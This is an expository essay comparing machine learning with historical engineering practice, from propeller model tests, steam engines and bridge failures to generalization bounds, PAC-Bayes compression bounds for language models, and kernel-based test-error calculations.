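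The first batch of propellers in Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* varied five features of the blade: its pitch (how far the propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood), whether the pitch was the same all along the blade, and the blade's width, outline and cross-section. Durand chose three values for pitch and two for each of the others, which gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. He and Lesley made a wooden model of each, three feet across, to test in a wind tunnel. This is close to the kind of controlled experiment that Rahimi and Recht wanted from machine learning.

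To use the results, a designer had to get from a three-foot model to a full-size propeller. Suppose that the thrust T depends only on the density of the air ρ, the propeller's diameter D, its forward speed V and the number of turns per second N. Whatever the exact law is, its units have to come out as a force, which forces it into the form

$$T = \rho D^2 V^2 \, f\!\left(\frac{V}{ND}\right)$$

The ratio V/ND is the distance the aircraft moves forward in one turn, measured in propeller diameters. It has no units, so it means the same thing for a model as for the real propeller. If two propellers have the same shape and the same V/ND, the air meets their blades at the same angles, and the unknown function f has the same value for both. Engineers can therefore measure f on the model without knowing why it has that value.

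Durand calculates the thrust of an 8-foot propeller that turns 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour, or 105.6 feet per second. Its V/ND is 105.6 / (20 × 8) = 0.66. At that ratio, the wind-tunnel curve for the matching model gives f = 0.00685 in his units. Air at 3,000 feet weighs 0.071 pounds per cubic foot, so the thrust is 0.00685 × 0.071 × 8² × 105.6² = 347 pounds. The same set of curves gives an efficiency of 74%.

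The argument depends on listing everything that affects thrust, and Durand knew that his list was incomplete. Air is slightly sticky, and matching the effect of its viscosity requires the product of speed and diameter to be the same for model and aircraft. For a three-foot model of the 8-foot propeller, that would mean a wind of 192 miles per hour. Air also compresses, and matching that effect requires the same speed as the aircraft, 72 miles per hour. No model can satisfy both conditions. Most of Durand's tests used winds of about 30 or 40 miles per hour, which satisfied neither. He judged that both effects were usually small, but said that only experience with full-size propellers, not abstract reasoning, could justify leaving them out.

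In 1924, Durand and Lesley flew five propellers on an aircraft and compared them with models of the same shape. They found that efficiency in flight was close to the model's, but thrust and power absorbed were both 6 to 10% higher than the model tests predicted (*Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, 1926). Efficiency is thrust times speed divided by power, so the two errors largely cancelled. A designer could therefore rely on the model tests for efficiency, but needed a correction when matching a propeller to an engine.

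Theory could not yet replace tests of model propellers. Aerodynamicists could treat each slice of a blade as a small wing and add up the forces, but this method needed several corrections. Durand and Lesley (1925) reported in *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* that no generally accepted theory could supply them.

### What engineering science is

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of engineering who wrote a well-known study of the propeller tests, thought this work was a kind of knowledge in its own right. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001), he argues that scientists do research to know something, whereas the final aim of engineering is to design, make or operate something. Engineering science is research that looks like science from day to day but takes its questions from practice. He borrows a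 test from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that such knowledge would lose all interest if people stopped using the device it is about. By that test, most of what builders know about training neural networks is engineering science.

Engineering science also includes checking whether a theory is good enough to design with, which is different from checking whether it is true. Vincenti gives an example from his own work in the late 1940s. A new theory of supersonic flight predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest line were nearer the front. He and his colleagues tested two such wings at about one and a half times the speed of sound and found that the one with its thickest line nearer the front had more drag.

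The theory ignored friction, so the team examined its effect. Air close to a wing can flow in smooth layers or become turbulent, and turbulent flow causes more friction and dries a wet surface faster. The team coated the wings with a mainly glycerin mixture, ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the surface was still wet. Flow was smooth over about three quarters of the wing that the theory rated worse, but only about a quarter of the other. The change of shape that reduced the drag from air pressure had also made more of the flow turbulent. The theory may have been right about pressure, but a designer who followed it would have built the worse wing.

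Some engineering knowledge is more a procedure than a formula. In the 1920s, most aircraft designers left air-cooled engines exposed to keep them cool. Engineers at NACA, the American government's aeronautics agency, found that a metal cover around the engine could cut drag and improve cooling. On one test aircraft, the cover raised the top speed from 118 to 137 miles per hour. But the best shape depended on the aircraft behind it, and Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* describes the achievement as a method for fitting covers. By this standard, a training recipe that needs adjusting for each new network can still count as engineering knowledge.

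### Steam engines before and after Carnot

The dates support LeCun's example of the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a major improvement, the separate condenser, in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave the subject its modern form around 1850, when steam had already been powering industry for generations.

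Builders could still learn from models and measurements in the meantime. Watt began with a small model of Newcomen's engine that he had to repair for the University of Glasgow. It ran out of steam after a few strokes, although full-size engines of the same design kept going. A small cylinder has more surface for its volume than a large one, so it wastes a larger share of its steam heating the metal. Watt measured the waste and saw that full-size engines also lost steam this way, though a smaller share, because they cooled and reheated the cylinder at every stroke. The model was useful because the difference in its behaviour led him to this fault. His condenser let the cylinder stay hot.

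Carnot asked a question that no amount of tinkering could answer, which was whether there is a limit to how much work an engine can get from heat. He argued that a perfectly reversible engine sets the limit. In its modern form the argument supposes that some other engine did better between the same two temperatures. It could then drive the reversible engine backwards, as a heat pump, and the pair would move heat from cold to hot with no outside help. That never happens, so no engine can do better. The limit depends only on the two temperatures, measured from absolute zero:

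$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

For steam at 150°C (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin), Carnot's formula gives a maximum efficiency of 1 − 313/423, or 26%. An investor can therefore reject, without seeing the drawings, any claim that an engine turns 30% of its heat into work between those temperatures. A designer can also see from the formula that hotter steam raises the limit. The formula does not give the efficiency of a particular engine, which also depends on friction, leaks and lost heat and was usually far lower.

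Invention generally came before theory in the steam engine's first century, but later engines sometimes started from theory. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine as close as possible to Carnot's ideal. His original scheme was impractical, and he needed years of trials to get a working engine, but he would not have started without the theory.

Thermodynamics did much less for safety, which was the point of Hoogland's comparison between AI and steam engines. Whether a boiler bursts depends on the strength of its plates and the state of its rivets, not on Carnot's limit. Regular inspection did much to reduce explosions.

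### Bridges that fell

While Fairbairn was breaking tubes, Stephenson was also building a more ordinary bridge on the same railway, over the River Dee at Chester. Its cast-iron girders, which he had reinforced with wrought-iron bars, followed a familiar design, but their 98-foot spans were unusually long for it. In May 1847, after the bridge had carried trains for about six months, a girder broke under one and five people died. His colleagues had finished the last of the six tests on the model tube only a month earlier. Stephenson had taken much less trouble over the girders, whose design everybody thought they understood, than over the unfamiliar tube.

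Engineers still disagree about exactly how the girder failed. One explanation is that it twisted sideways, which a simple bending calculation does not cover. Short girders have little tendency to twist, so designers could ignore the problem until spans grew. Loading a bridge before opening it was not a complete safeguard either, because the test covered only that day's load and conditions. Such tests were also partly for show. *Iron, Engineering and Architectural History in Crisis* (Taylor, 2013) mentions public demonstrations of strength before some iron bridges opened.

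The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is a clear case of a good theory used outside its range. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on deflection theory, which accounts for how a suspension bridge's cables change shape under load. According to the theory, the heavy cables of a long bridge do much to steady the deck, so the deck can be lighter and more flexible than older methods required. This is correct for traffic and steady wind pressure. Moisseiff gave the bridge a 2,800-foot main span with side girders only 8 feet deep.

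The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, although it was designed to withstand the steady pressure of a much stronger wind. As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around itself, and the changed flow pushed it further in the direction it was already moving. Each swing took more energy from the wind than the structure could absorb. The deflection theory used to design the bridge has no term for this effect. Wind had damaged earlier suspension bridges, including Thomas Telford's 1826 bridge over the Menai Strait, but by the 1930s designers no longer treated such accidents as a warning.

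In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker proposed that such bridge failures follow a pattern. Engineers introduce a new type of bridge with great care, grow confident as it succeeds, and build longer and lighter versions until an effect that had never mattered before destroys one. Their cases were the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and several steel box girders around 1970, roughly one every 30 years. The box girders failed when thin plates buckled, a kind of failure Fairbairn already knew about.

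In an American Scientist article, the author recalls extending the series and expecting a dramatic failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers. No completed one had collapsed, and the author then asked whether some other type had become unstable instead. London's Millennium footbridge, which swayed alarmingly under pedestrians when it opened in 2000, is an obvious candidate. But a prediction is hard to get wrong if it can be moved to another type of bridge and a wobble counts as a failure. Five cases chosen in hindsight are little evidence for a 30-year cycle. The mechanism is more convincing because it needs no cycle. Designers can't tell from a standing bridge how much larger its safety margin was than it needed to be, so a run of successes can tempt them to reduce a margin they have never measured.

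### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Hodgkinson and Durand both made useful predictions before they had a full explanation, using a partial theory, many small experiments and a rule for scaling the results to full size. They needed enough theory to know what to keep the same between the model and the real thing. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon compared small networks to model bridges. A small model of a bridge is informative only if its builder knows how material properties change with size, and he thinks the same is true of using a small network to choose the learning rate for a large one.

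The failures of the Dee and Tacoma bridges also support the analogy. They show that a calculation, like a fitted curve, can be wrong beyond the sizes people have tested, and engineers learned the limits of their formulas partly from such failures.

The analogy is weakest on what the builder designs. In the same interview, Daniel Kunin, the co-leader of the learning mechanics paper, pointed out that a bridge designer designs the bridge itself, whereas a neural network designer designs a process that produces the network. When the bottom of Fairbairn's model tore, he could rivet on a thicker plate, but a language model that gives bad legal advice has no corresponding part to reinforce. Its builder can change the data or train it further, but further training alters parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, and may make it worse at them.

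The demands on a bridge are also easier to write down. Clark reckoned that a line of locomotives weighs about a ton per foot, so a 450-foot span full of them has to carry 450 tons. Fairbairn wanted the tube to hold 2,000 tons besides its own weight. Engineers can add wind and fatigue to the list of demands, although Tacoma Narrows shows that the list can be incomplete. People can ask a chatbot anything, and nobody can say what the equivalent of ten times the expected load would be.

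Builders of learning systems are better off in other respects. A researcher can train hundreds of small networks in a day, changing one setting at a time as Durand did, whereas Fairbairn's six tests on the large model took nine months. Researchers also avoid the measurement problems of the early tests at Millwall, where the timber supports sank under the load. When the team there tried a better method, they found that the old one could be wrong by more than an inch, on a tube that bent only about four inches before it broke. But network researchers don't yet have many ratios like V/ND for deciding what to hold fixed as a network grows.

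## Guaranteeing performance on new data

Learning theorists have tried to guarantee the performance of trained models by proving a generalization bound, an upper limit on test error that holds whatever the data look like. A bound is weaker than a forecast, since a limit of 30% is still correct for a model whose error turns out to be 3%. But a builder who had a good bound could rely on it without understanding the data, much as a structural engineer keeps the stress in a beam below 0.6 of yield to leave room for things nobody has calculated.

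### The classical promise

Suppose a builder fixes a finite set of possible models, H, before looking at any data, and training then picks one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

|H| is the number of models in the set, ln is the natural logarithm and n is the number of training examples. The builder chooses δ, the risk that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the limit fails. "Test error" means the error rate over all the data the source could produce.

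The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens for at least one of |H| models is at most the sum of their individual bounds, $|H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root above. The bound has to cover every model because training selects for low training error, which a model can have by luck. If 1,024 models guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right, and training would pick that one.

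The size of H is easiest to measure in bits. Descriptions 8,000 bits long (one kilobyte) can distinguish 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ models, so ln|H| is 8,000 × 0.693, or 5,545. If n is 50,000, the training error is 5% and δ is 0.05, then ln(1/δ) is about 3. The square root is √(5,548 / 100,000) = 0.236, and the bound is 5% + 23.6%, or about 29%. For a model that needs 80,000 bits, the bound is about 80%. The choice of δ hardly matters, since cutting the risk from one in twenty to one in a million raises the first bound by only 0.02 percentage points.

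The builder can calculate the square root before collecting any data, but must train the model to find the training error. The formula can also be used to calculate how many examples a given margin requires. Reducing the margin for an 8,000-bit model to 5 points takes about 1.1 million examples.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the data the model will later be used on. So it does not cover even a slight change of source, such as the change from the original ImageNet test set to the rebuilt one.

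### Networks that can memorize anything

A small modern network with 1,649,402 parameters takes 52.8 million bits to describe at the usual 32 bits per parameter. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives a margin of about 1,900%. Because no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound is true but useless, which theorists call vacuous. Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would require 1.8 billion examples.

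Counting bits is a crude way to measure a set of models. The best known of the subtler measures is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. It need not follow the number of parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, however, the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the VC bound vacuous.

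Even if a network can represent a vast number of functions, a guarantee might still be possible if training only ever reached a small, simple subset of them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) tested this by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and training as before. The 1.65-million-parameter network above learned all the random labels but got only 9.78% of the test images right, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, and it got 85.75% of the test images right.

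Zhang and colleagues had switched off the usual regularizers, which discourage complicated solutions. Switching them on raised test accuracy only to 89.05%, so they can't be the main reason the network did well. On ImageNet, another network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

These results rule out a useful bound on the error on new data that depends only on the network, the training procedure, the number of examples and the training error, because all four were the same for the true and the random labels. Such a bound has to be at least 90% for the random labels, since that was the actual error, so it must also be at least 90% for the true labels, where the actual error was about 14%. A better proof would not change this, so a useful bound has to depend on something that differs between the two runs.

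Theorists then tried counting only the models that gradient descent produces on a given kind of data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that even this can fail. Uniform convergence requires training error and test error to be close for every model in a set at once. The paper gives examples in which every model that gradient descent outputs has a test error below some small ε, yet the best two-sided uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and test error is greater than 1 − ε. This can happen if each model is nearly always right on fresh data but wrong on every example of some other, equally likely training set. The bound has to cover every pairing of a model with a likely training set, so it must allow for a gap of nearly 100%. The result concerns plain gradient descent. According to *Explaining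 generalization in deep learning* (2021), uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit regularizer.

Other researchers gave up on guarantees and looked for any measurable quantity that rises and falls with the gap between training and test error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 networks, systematically varying common hyperparameters, and compared more than 40 candidate measures. Some failed surprisingly and others looked promising. However, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluates 24 measures derived from theirs, using 1.6 million comparisons to examine each measure's worst-case as well as average performance. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) likewise argues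 that many of these measures are fragile.

### Charging for compressed size

The repair that worked keeps the classical formula and changes one term. Before seeing the data, the builder gives each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). A model with a large weight gets a tight bound, however many others are in the set. The usual choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit in the model's compressed description. The new term then depends on the compressed size of the model that training found. A network of 52.8 million bits that compresses to 8,000 bits gets the 29% bound from the first example, plus a little for stating the description's length.

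This bound does distinguish real labels from random ones. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and no much shorter description can reproduce it. For a description of that length, the formula gives a margin of 107%. Because the margin exceeds 100%, the bound correctly guarantees nothing for a network that has memorized random labels.

A related method, PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), calculates the complexity penalty for a whole region of models instead of a single one. If the training error hardly changes when a parameter moves between 0.31 and 0.35, the penalty doesn't have to include the information needed to specify its third decimal place. The exact penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the final spread of models differs from the initial weighting.

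Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to get what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. They trained networks to sort MNIST digits into two groups, then searched around each solution for the broadest region that still had a low error. Their upper bounds on test error were 16 to 22%. These bounds apply to a network that draws its parameters at random from the region each time it is used. In the same paper, checking the networks on held-out examples gave a bound of about 3%, which is the figure that matters to a builder.

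Testing on held-out data is the natural alternative to any bound that needs a finished model. If the model is fixed before the test begins, H contains only that model, so ln|H| is zero. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is then 1.2 percentage points.

Useful bounds were harder to obtain for larger image datasets. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained bounds for ImageNet by compressing networks with standard tools, but describes them as "far from tight". It estimates that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it compressed to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size the team had achieved. At that size, with ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, the simple formula would give an upper limit of about 36% on the error, close to the true error of 30%.

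In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks much further by changing the training method. They fixed a random starting point and a modest number of random directions, and trained only the distance to move in each direction. They then rounded those distances to a few allowed values. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the starting point and directions, so only the distances count toward the compressed size. On CIFAR-10, this gave an upper limit of 58.2% on the error rate, compared with 90% for random guessing.

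Lotfi and colleagues also report a much lower limit of 16.6%, which they get by letting the weights P depend on part of the training data. They warn against reading much into such figures, because the first part of the data already trains a good model, the rest then serves as a test set, and a simple check on held-out data does about as well. The 58.2% limit is therefore the fairer measure of what compression can guarantee.

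### Guarantees for language models

Language models add two difficulties. The first is that the formula applies only to errors with a known range, but a language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Mixing a small amount of random guessing into every prediction limits the loss. The second is that the tokens in a document depend on one another, so they are not independent examples.

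*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the second problem by treating each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead treated each token as an example, using a theorem about sequences in which each step depends on the last. This provided billions of data points, which allowed much longer descriptions. Both papers measure loss in bits per token, where one bit equals 0.69 on the scale used so far.

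| Model | Unit of data | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained normally | Document | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small, trained in compressed form | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small, rounded after training | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Large, rounded after training | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, rounded after training | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
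| LLaMA2-70B, rounded after training | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The 2023 guarantee covers a compressed version of GPT-2 Small that performs too poorly to be useful. The compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits on new text, compared with 4.35 for the normal version, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. Its error rate in picking the next token was guaranteed to be at most 96.41%.

The 2024 bounds apply to models that write well, but they limit the loss only on new continuations of contexts that were in the training data. They can also rank models wrongly. LLaMA2-70B predicts text better than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its bound is worse because its file is larger.

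*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the method further for models that get about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient use of a fixed compute budget. In a typical case from the paper, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and parameters rounded to 3 bits, the test loss can exceed the training loss by at most about 1.8, measured in natural logarithms. If the training loss is 2, the test loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 3.8. This is a perplexity of about 45, compared with about 7 on the training data and 50,000 for random guessing. The real gap is usually very small when a model sees each piece of text only once, so the bound overestimates it by nearly 1.8.

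This comes closer than the other repairs to something a builder could calculate beforehand. The two largest terms, about 1.7 of the 1.8, depend only on the vocabulary, the tokens per parameter and the bits per parameter, all of which the builder can choose in advance. The remainder requires a trained model, because it depends on how much the loss varies from token to token and how much damage the rounding does. The training loss, to which the builder adds the 1.8, also requires a trained model.

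Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model can have absorbed from its training data. They took the loss on each token when the model reached it in training and subtracted the final loss. The information absorbed is roughly at most the sum of these differences. In Pythia, a family of openly documented models, this sum grew only as about the square root of model size, while the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size. Larger models therefore hold less information per training token, and the guarantee tightens with scale. A builder with a scaling law for the loss could project this version of the bound for a model that has not been built, but the result would be an extrapolation and no longer a guarantee.

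Newer bounds still start from a trained model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with a count of the internal features a model uses. For Gemma-2B, it guarantees a loss of at most 13.6 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.4 and a loss of 18.0 from guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

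### Whether simplicity explains success

Even if these bounds are poor predictions, they might explain why networks work. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that they do, and that the random-label experiments never required anyone to rethink generalization. (Wilson co-authored the papers by Lotfi and Finzi, so this is partly a defense of his own research.) In his view, a good learner combines a very flexible set of models with a mild preference for simple ones. His example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power. Given points on a straight line, it fits a straight line, because the penalty discourages the higher terms. Given pure noise, it uses those terms and fits the noise perfectly. The same behavior seemed strange in neural networks, and the compression bounds describe it in both.

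Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the newer accounts don't justify their preference for simple models. The classical theorems relate the size of a set of models to the gap between training and test error, without assuming anything about which models are true. The newer accounts prefer models that are individually simple, but which models count as simple depends on the code used to describe them. Compression bounds hold under any code fixed in advance, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in that code. This is an assumption about the data, and calling it Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't justify it.

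The bounds also don't explain how training finds a simple solution. Wilson's partial answer is that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible parameters than complicated ones. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. If that holds generally, training doesn't need a special bias toward simple solutions, because most parameters with low training loss already give one. But he says it is an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased toward simplicity, and Finzi and colleagues also concede that they show a model's complexity is low without explaining why.

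Wilson argues persuasively that the old mathematics is compatible with deep learning, but his method for computing a bound requires training a model and then measuring its file size. To compute the bound before training, a builder would need to know how much the network will compress after learning from their particular data, and the theory gives no way to predict this.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, seems to show that no general theory can guarantee performance on new data. It holds that if every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs they have not seen. For example, three switches have eight settings, and each setting turns a lamp on or leaves it off. Suppose a learner has seen six of the eight. There are four equally likely possibilities for the other two.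 Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both settings in one case, about one setting in two cases and about neither in the last, so its average accuracy is 50%.

The theorem allows one algorithm to do well on every problem people care about. Nearly all possible labellings are patternless, like the random labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but real problems are not a random sample of possible labellings. Wilson points out that one architecture, the transformer, now handles tasks that once had specialized networks, which would be very surprising if real problems were a random sample.

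It also does not contradict the classical bound, which holds for any source of data, because that bound limits the gap between training and test error, not the test error itself. If a builder trains a model from the 8,000-bit set in the first example on random labels from ten classes, the test error is 90%, and the bound implies that the training error will almost certainly be at least 66%. The builder can see from the training error that learning has failed, but only after training. To predict the test error before training, a builder has to assume something about the data. With a precise enough description of the data, theorists can sometimes calculate the average error directly.

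## Calculating test error from the data and the model

Theorists' methods for calculating average error without a training run are most complete for two simplified versions of a neural network: deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear operations, and kernel machines, which keep them but behave like networks whose parameters hardly change during training.

### Networks that only multiply and add

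Each layer of a deep linear network multiplies its input by a table of numbers. Multiplying by two tables is the same as multiplying by their product, so extra layers don't expand what the network can represent, and there is little practical reason to use them. But the layers still affect one another during training, as the parameters of the two-parameter model did. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations that describe this training for a network with one hidden layer.

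The calculation represents the data as a table of correlations between every input and every output. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into components. Each component links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, with a strength s. In data about living things, the strongest component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

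Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the parameters start small and lined up with the components. The components then don't interfere with one another. Each has a number a for its connection into the hidden layer and a number b for its connection out, and the network reproduces the component with strength ab. Under gradient descent with very small steps, these numbers obey

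$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

Here t counts passes through the training data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Their product u = ab changes at the rate a(db/dt) + b(da/dt), so

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

This is the growth equation of the two-parameter model, which each component now follows separately with its own s. Integrating gives the time it takes to get from a starting value u₀ to a later value u:

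$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, so that τ is 1,000, and the data have two components with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.001. The strong component is half learned after 1,037 steps and the weak one after 3,453. At step 2,000 the network has learned 99.95% of the strong component but only 5% of the weak one. The squared error, which is the sum of (s − u)² over the components, starts at 17 and falls to 0.97 by step 1,500, then only to 0.90 by step 2,000. The formula shows that most of the remaining error will disappear over the next few thousand steps, though somebody watching the error curve might stop the run before then.

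The theory also gives the final error of a network that is too narrow. A hidden layer with N units learns the N strongest components, so a single-unit network in this example would learn only the first component and finish with an error of 1.

Saxe and colleagues checked the growth curves on 32 items whose features came from a branching family tree. They simulated linear networks that started from small random parameters, rather than the specially aligned ones in the theory, and a network with a nonlinear hidden layer. The formula approximated both reasonably well, but they warned that its success with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

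All these figures are for the training data. They apply to new data only if the correlations in the training set match those of the source, which usually takes many examples. When examples are scarce, a different calculation is needed.

### Very wide networks as kernel machines

Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The builder chooses the measure of similarity, called the kernel. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, gives a similarity of 1 to identical inputs and, at its standard width, 0.607 to inputs that are a distance of 1 apart. If the only training example has an output of 6, the prediction for an input at that distance is 0.607 × 6, or about 3.6. With more examples, the method solves linear equations to find a coefficient for each example, so that its predictions match every training output. The builder can loosen the match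 by adding a "ridge", a number δ that discourages large coefficients.

A neural network has a kernel too. When gradient descent takes a step on one example, x′, it also changes the output for every other input x. The size of that change depends on how far the gradients of the two outputs point the same way:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

This is the neural tangent kernel. In the two-parameter model, the output is abx, so the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax) and the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. A small step that raises the output for an input of 2 by 0.4 therefore raises the output for an input of 3 by 0.6. But the step also changes a and b, which changes the kernel, so the equations of kernel regression, which assume a fixed kernel, don't apply.

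In a very wide network, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights stay nearly constant during training. Suppose the output is the sum of the contributions of N hidden units divided by √N, the scaling that standard starting values produce. Moving every unit by 1/√N in a helpful direction changes the output by N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. With 10,000 units, each one has to move by only about 1% of its size, so the gradients barely change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel computed from these gradients stays fixed during training if the network is infinitely wide. Training such a network on squared error in small steps then amounts to kernel regression, and theorists know how to calculate the average test error of kernel regression.

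### From eigenvalues to test error

The kernel and the input distribution together define a set of basic patterns, called modes. For inputs on a circle, the modes are waves of increasing frequency. Every target function is a weighted sum of modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much weight the kernel gives it.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, reduced the calculation to three steps. (Sollich had published an equivalent estimate in 2001, but with a harder derivation.)

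1. For n training examples, find the number κ that satisfies

$$n = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa}$$

2. Calculate each mode's learnability, the share of it that the trained model reproduces on average:

$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

3. Calculate the test error, where vᵢ is the weight of mode i in the target and σ² is the variance of any noise in the outputs:

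$$\text{test error} = \frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\left(\sum_i (1-L_i)^2\, v_i^2 + \sigma^2\right)$$

Take a kernel with 10 strong modes, whose eigenvalues are 1, and 1,000 weak modes, whose eigenvalues are 0.001. There are 110 training examples, with no noise and no ridge. The first step is to solve

$$\frac{10}{1+\kappa} + \frac{1000 \times 0.001}{0.001+\kappa} = 110$$

The solution is κ = 0.00899. A strong mode has learnability 1/1.00899 = 0.991, and a weak mode has learnability 0.001/0.00999 = 0.100. The squares of all the learnabilities add up to 19.8, so the factor in front of the bracket is 110/(110 − 19.8), or 1.22. If the target consists of strong modes, the test error is 1.22 × 0.0089², about 0.0001 of the target's variance. If the target consists of weak modes, the error is 1.22 × 0.9², about 0.99 of the variance, which is hardly better than predicting the average every time.

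The learnabilities here add up to 110, the number of training examples. The ten strong modes account for 9.9 of the total. The other 100.1 is spread over a thousand weak modes, so each has a learnability of only about 0.1. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that without a ridge, the learnabilities always add up to the number of training examples. This law is a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem, because a kernel can raise the learnability of one mode only by lowering that of others.

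Repeating the calculation for other amounts of data gives these errors, as shares of the target's variance:

| Training examples | Error on a strong-mode target | Error on a weak-mode target | Factor that multiplies noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 2.13 | 2.1 |
| 110 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 510 | 0.000002 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | below 0.000001 | 0.01 | 101 |

With ten examples, a weak-mode target gives an error of more than twice its variance, which is worse than with no data. This happens because the model fits the weak pattern with strong ones. In the last row, there are nearly as many examples as modes (1,010), and the model fits noise in the outputs at the expense of wild predictions elsewhere. Noise with a variance of 0.1 then produces an error of about 10. A ridge of 1 would cut the factor from 101 to 1.2 but lower the learnability of a weak mode from 0.99 to 0.38, a tradeoff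 the builder can weigh before fitting anything.

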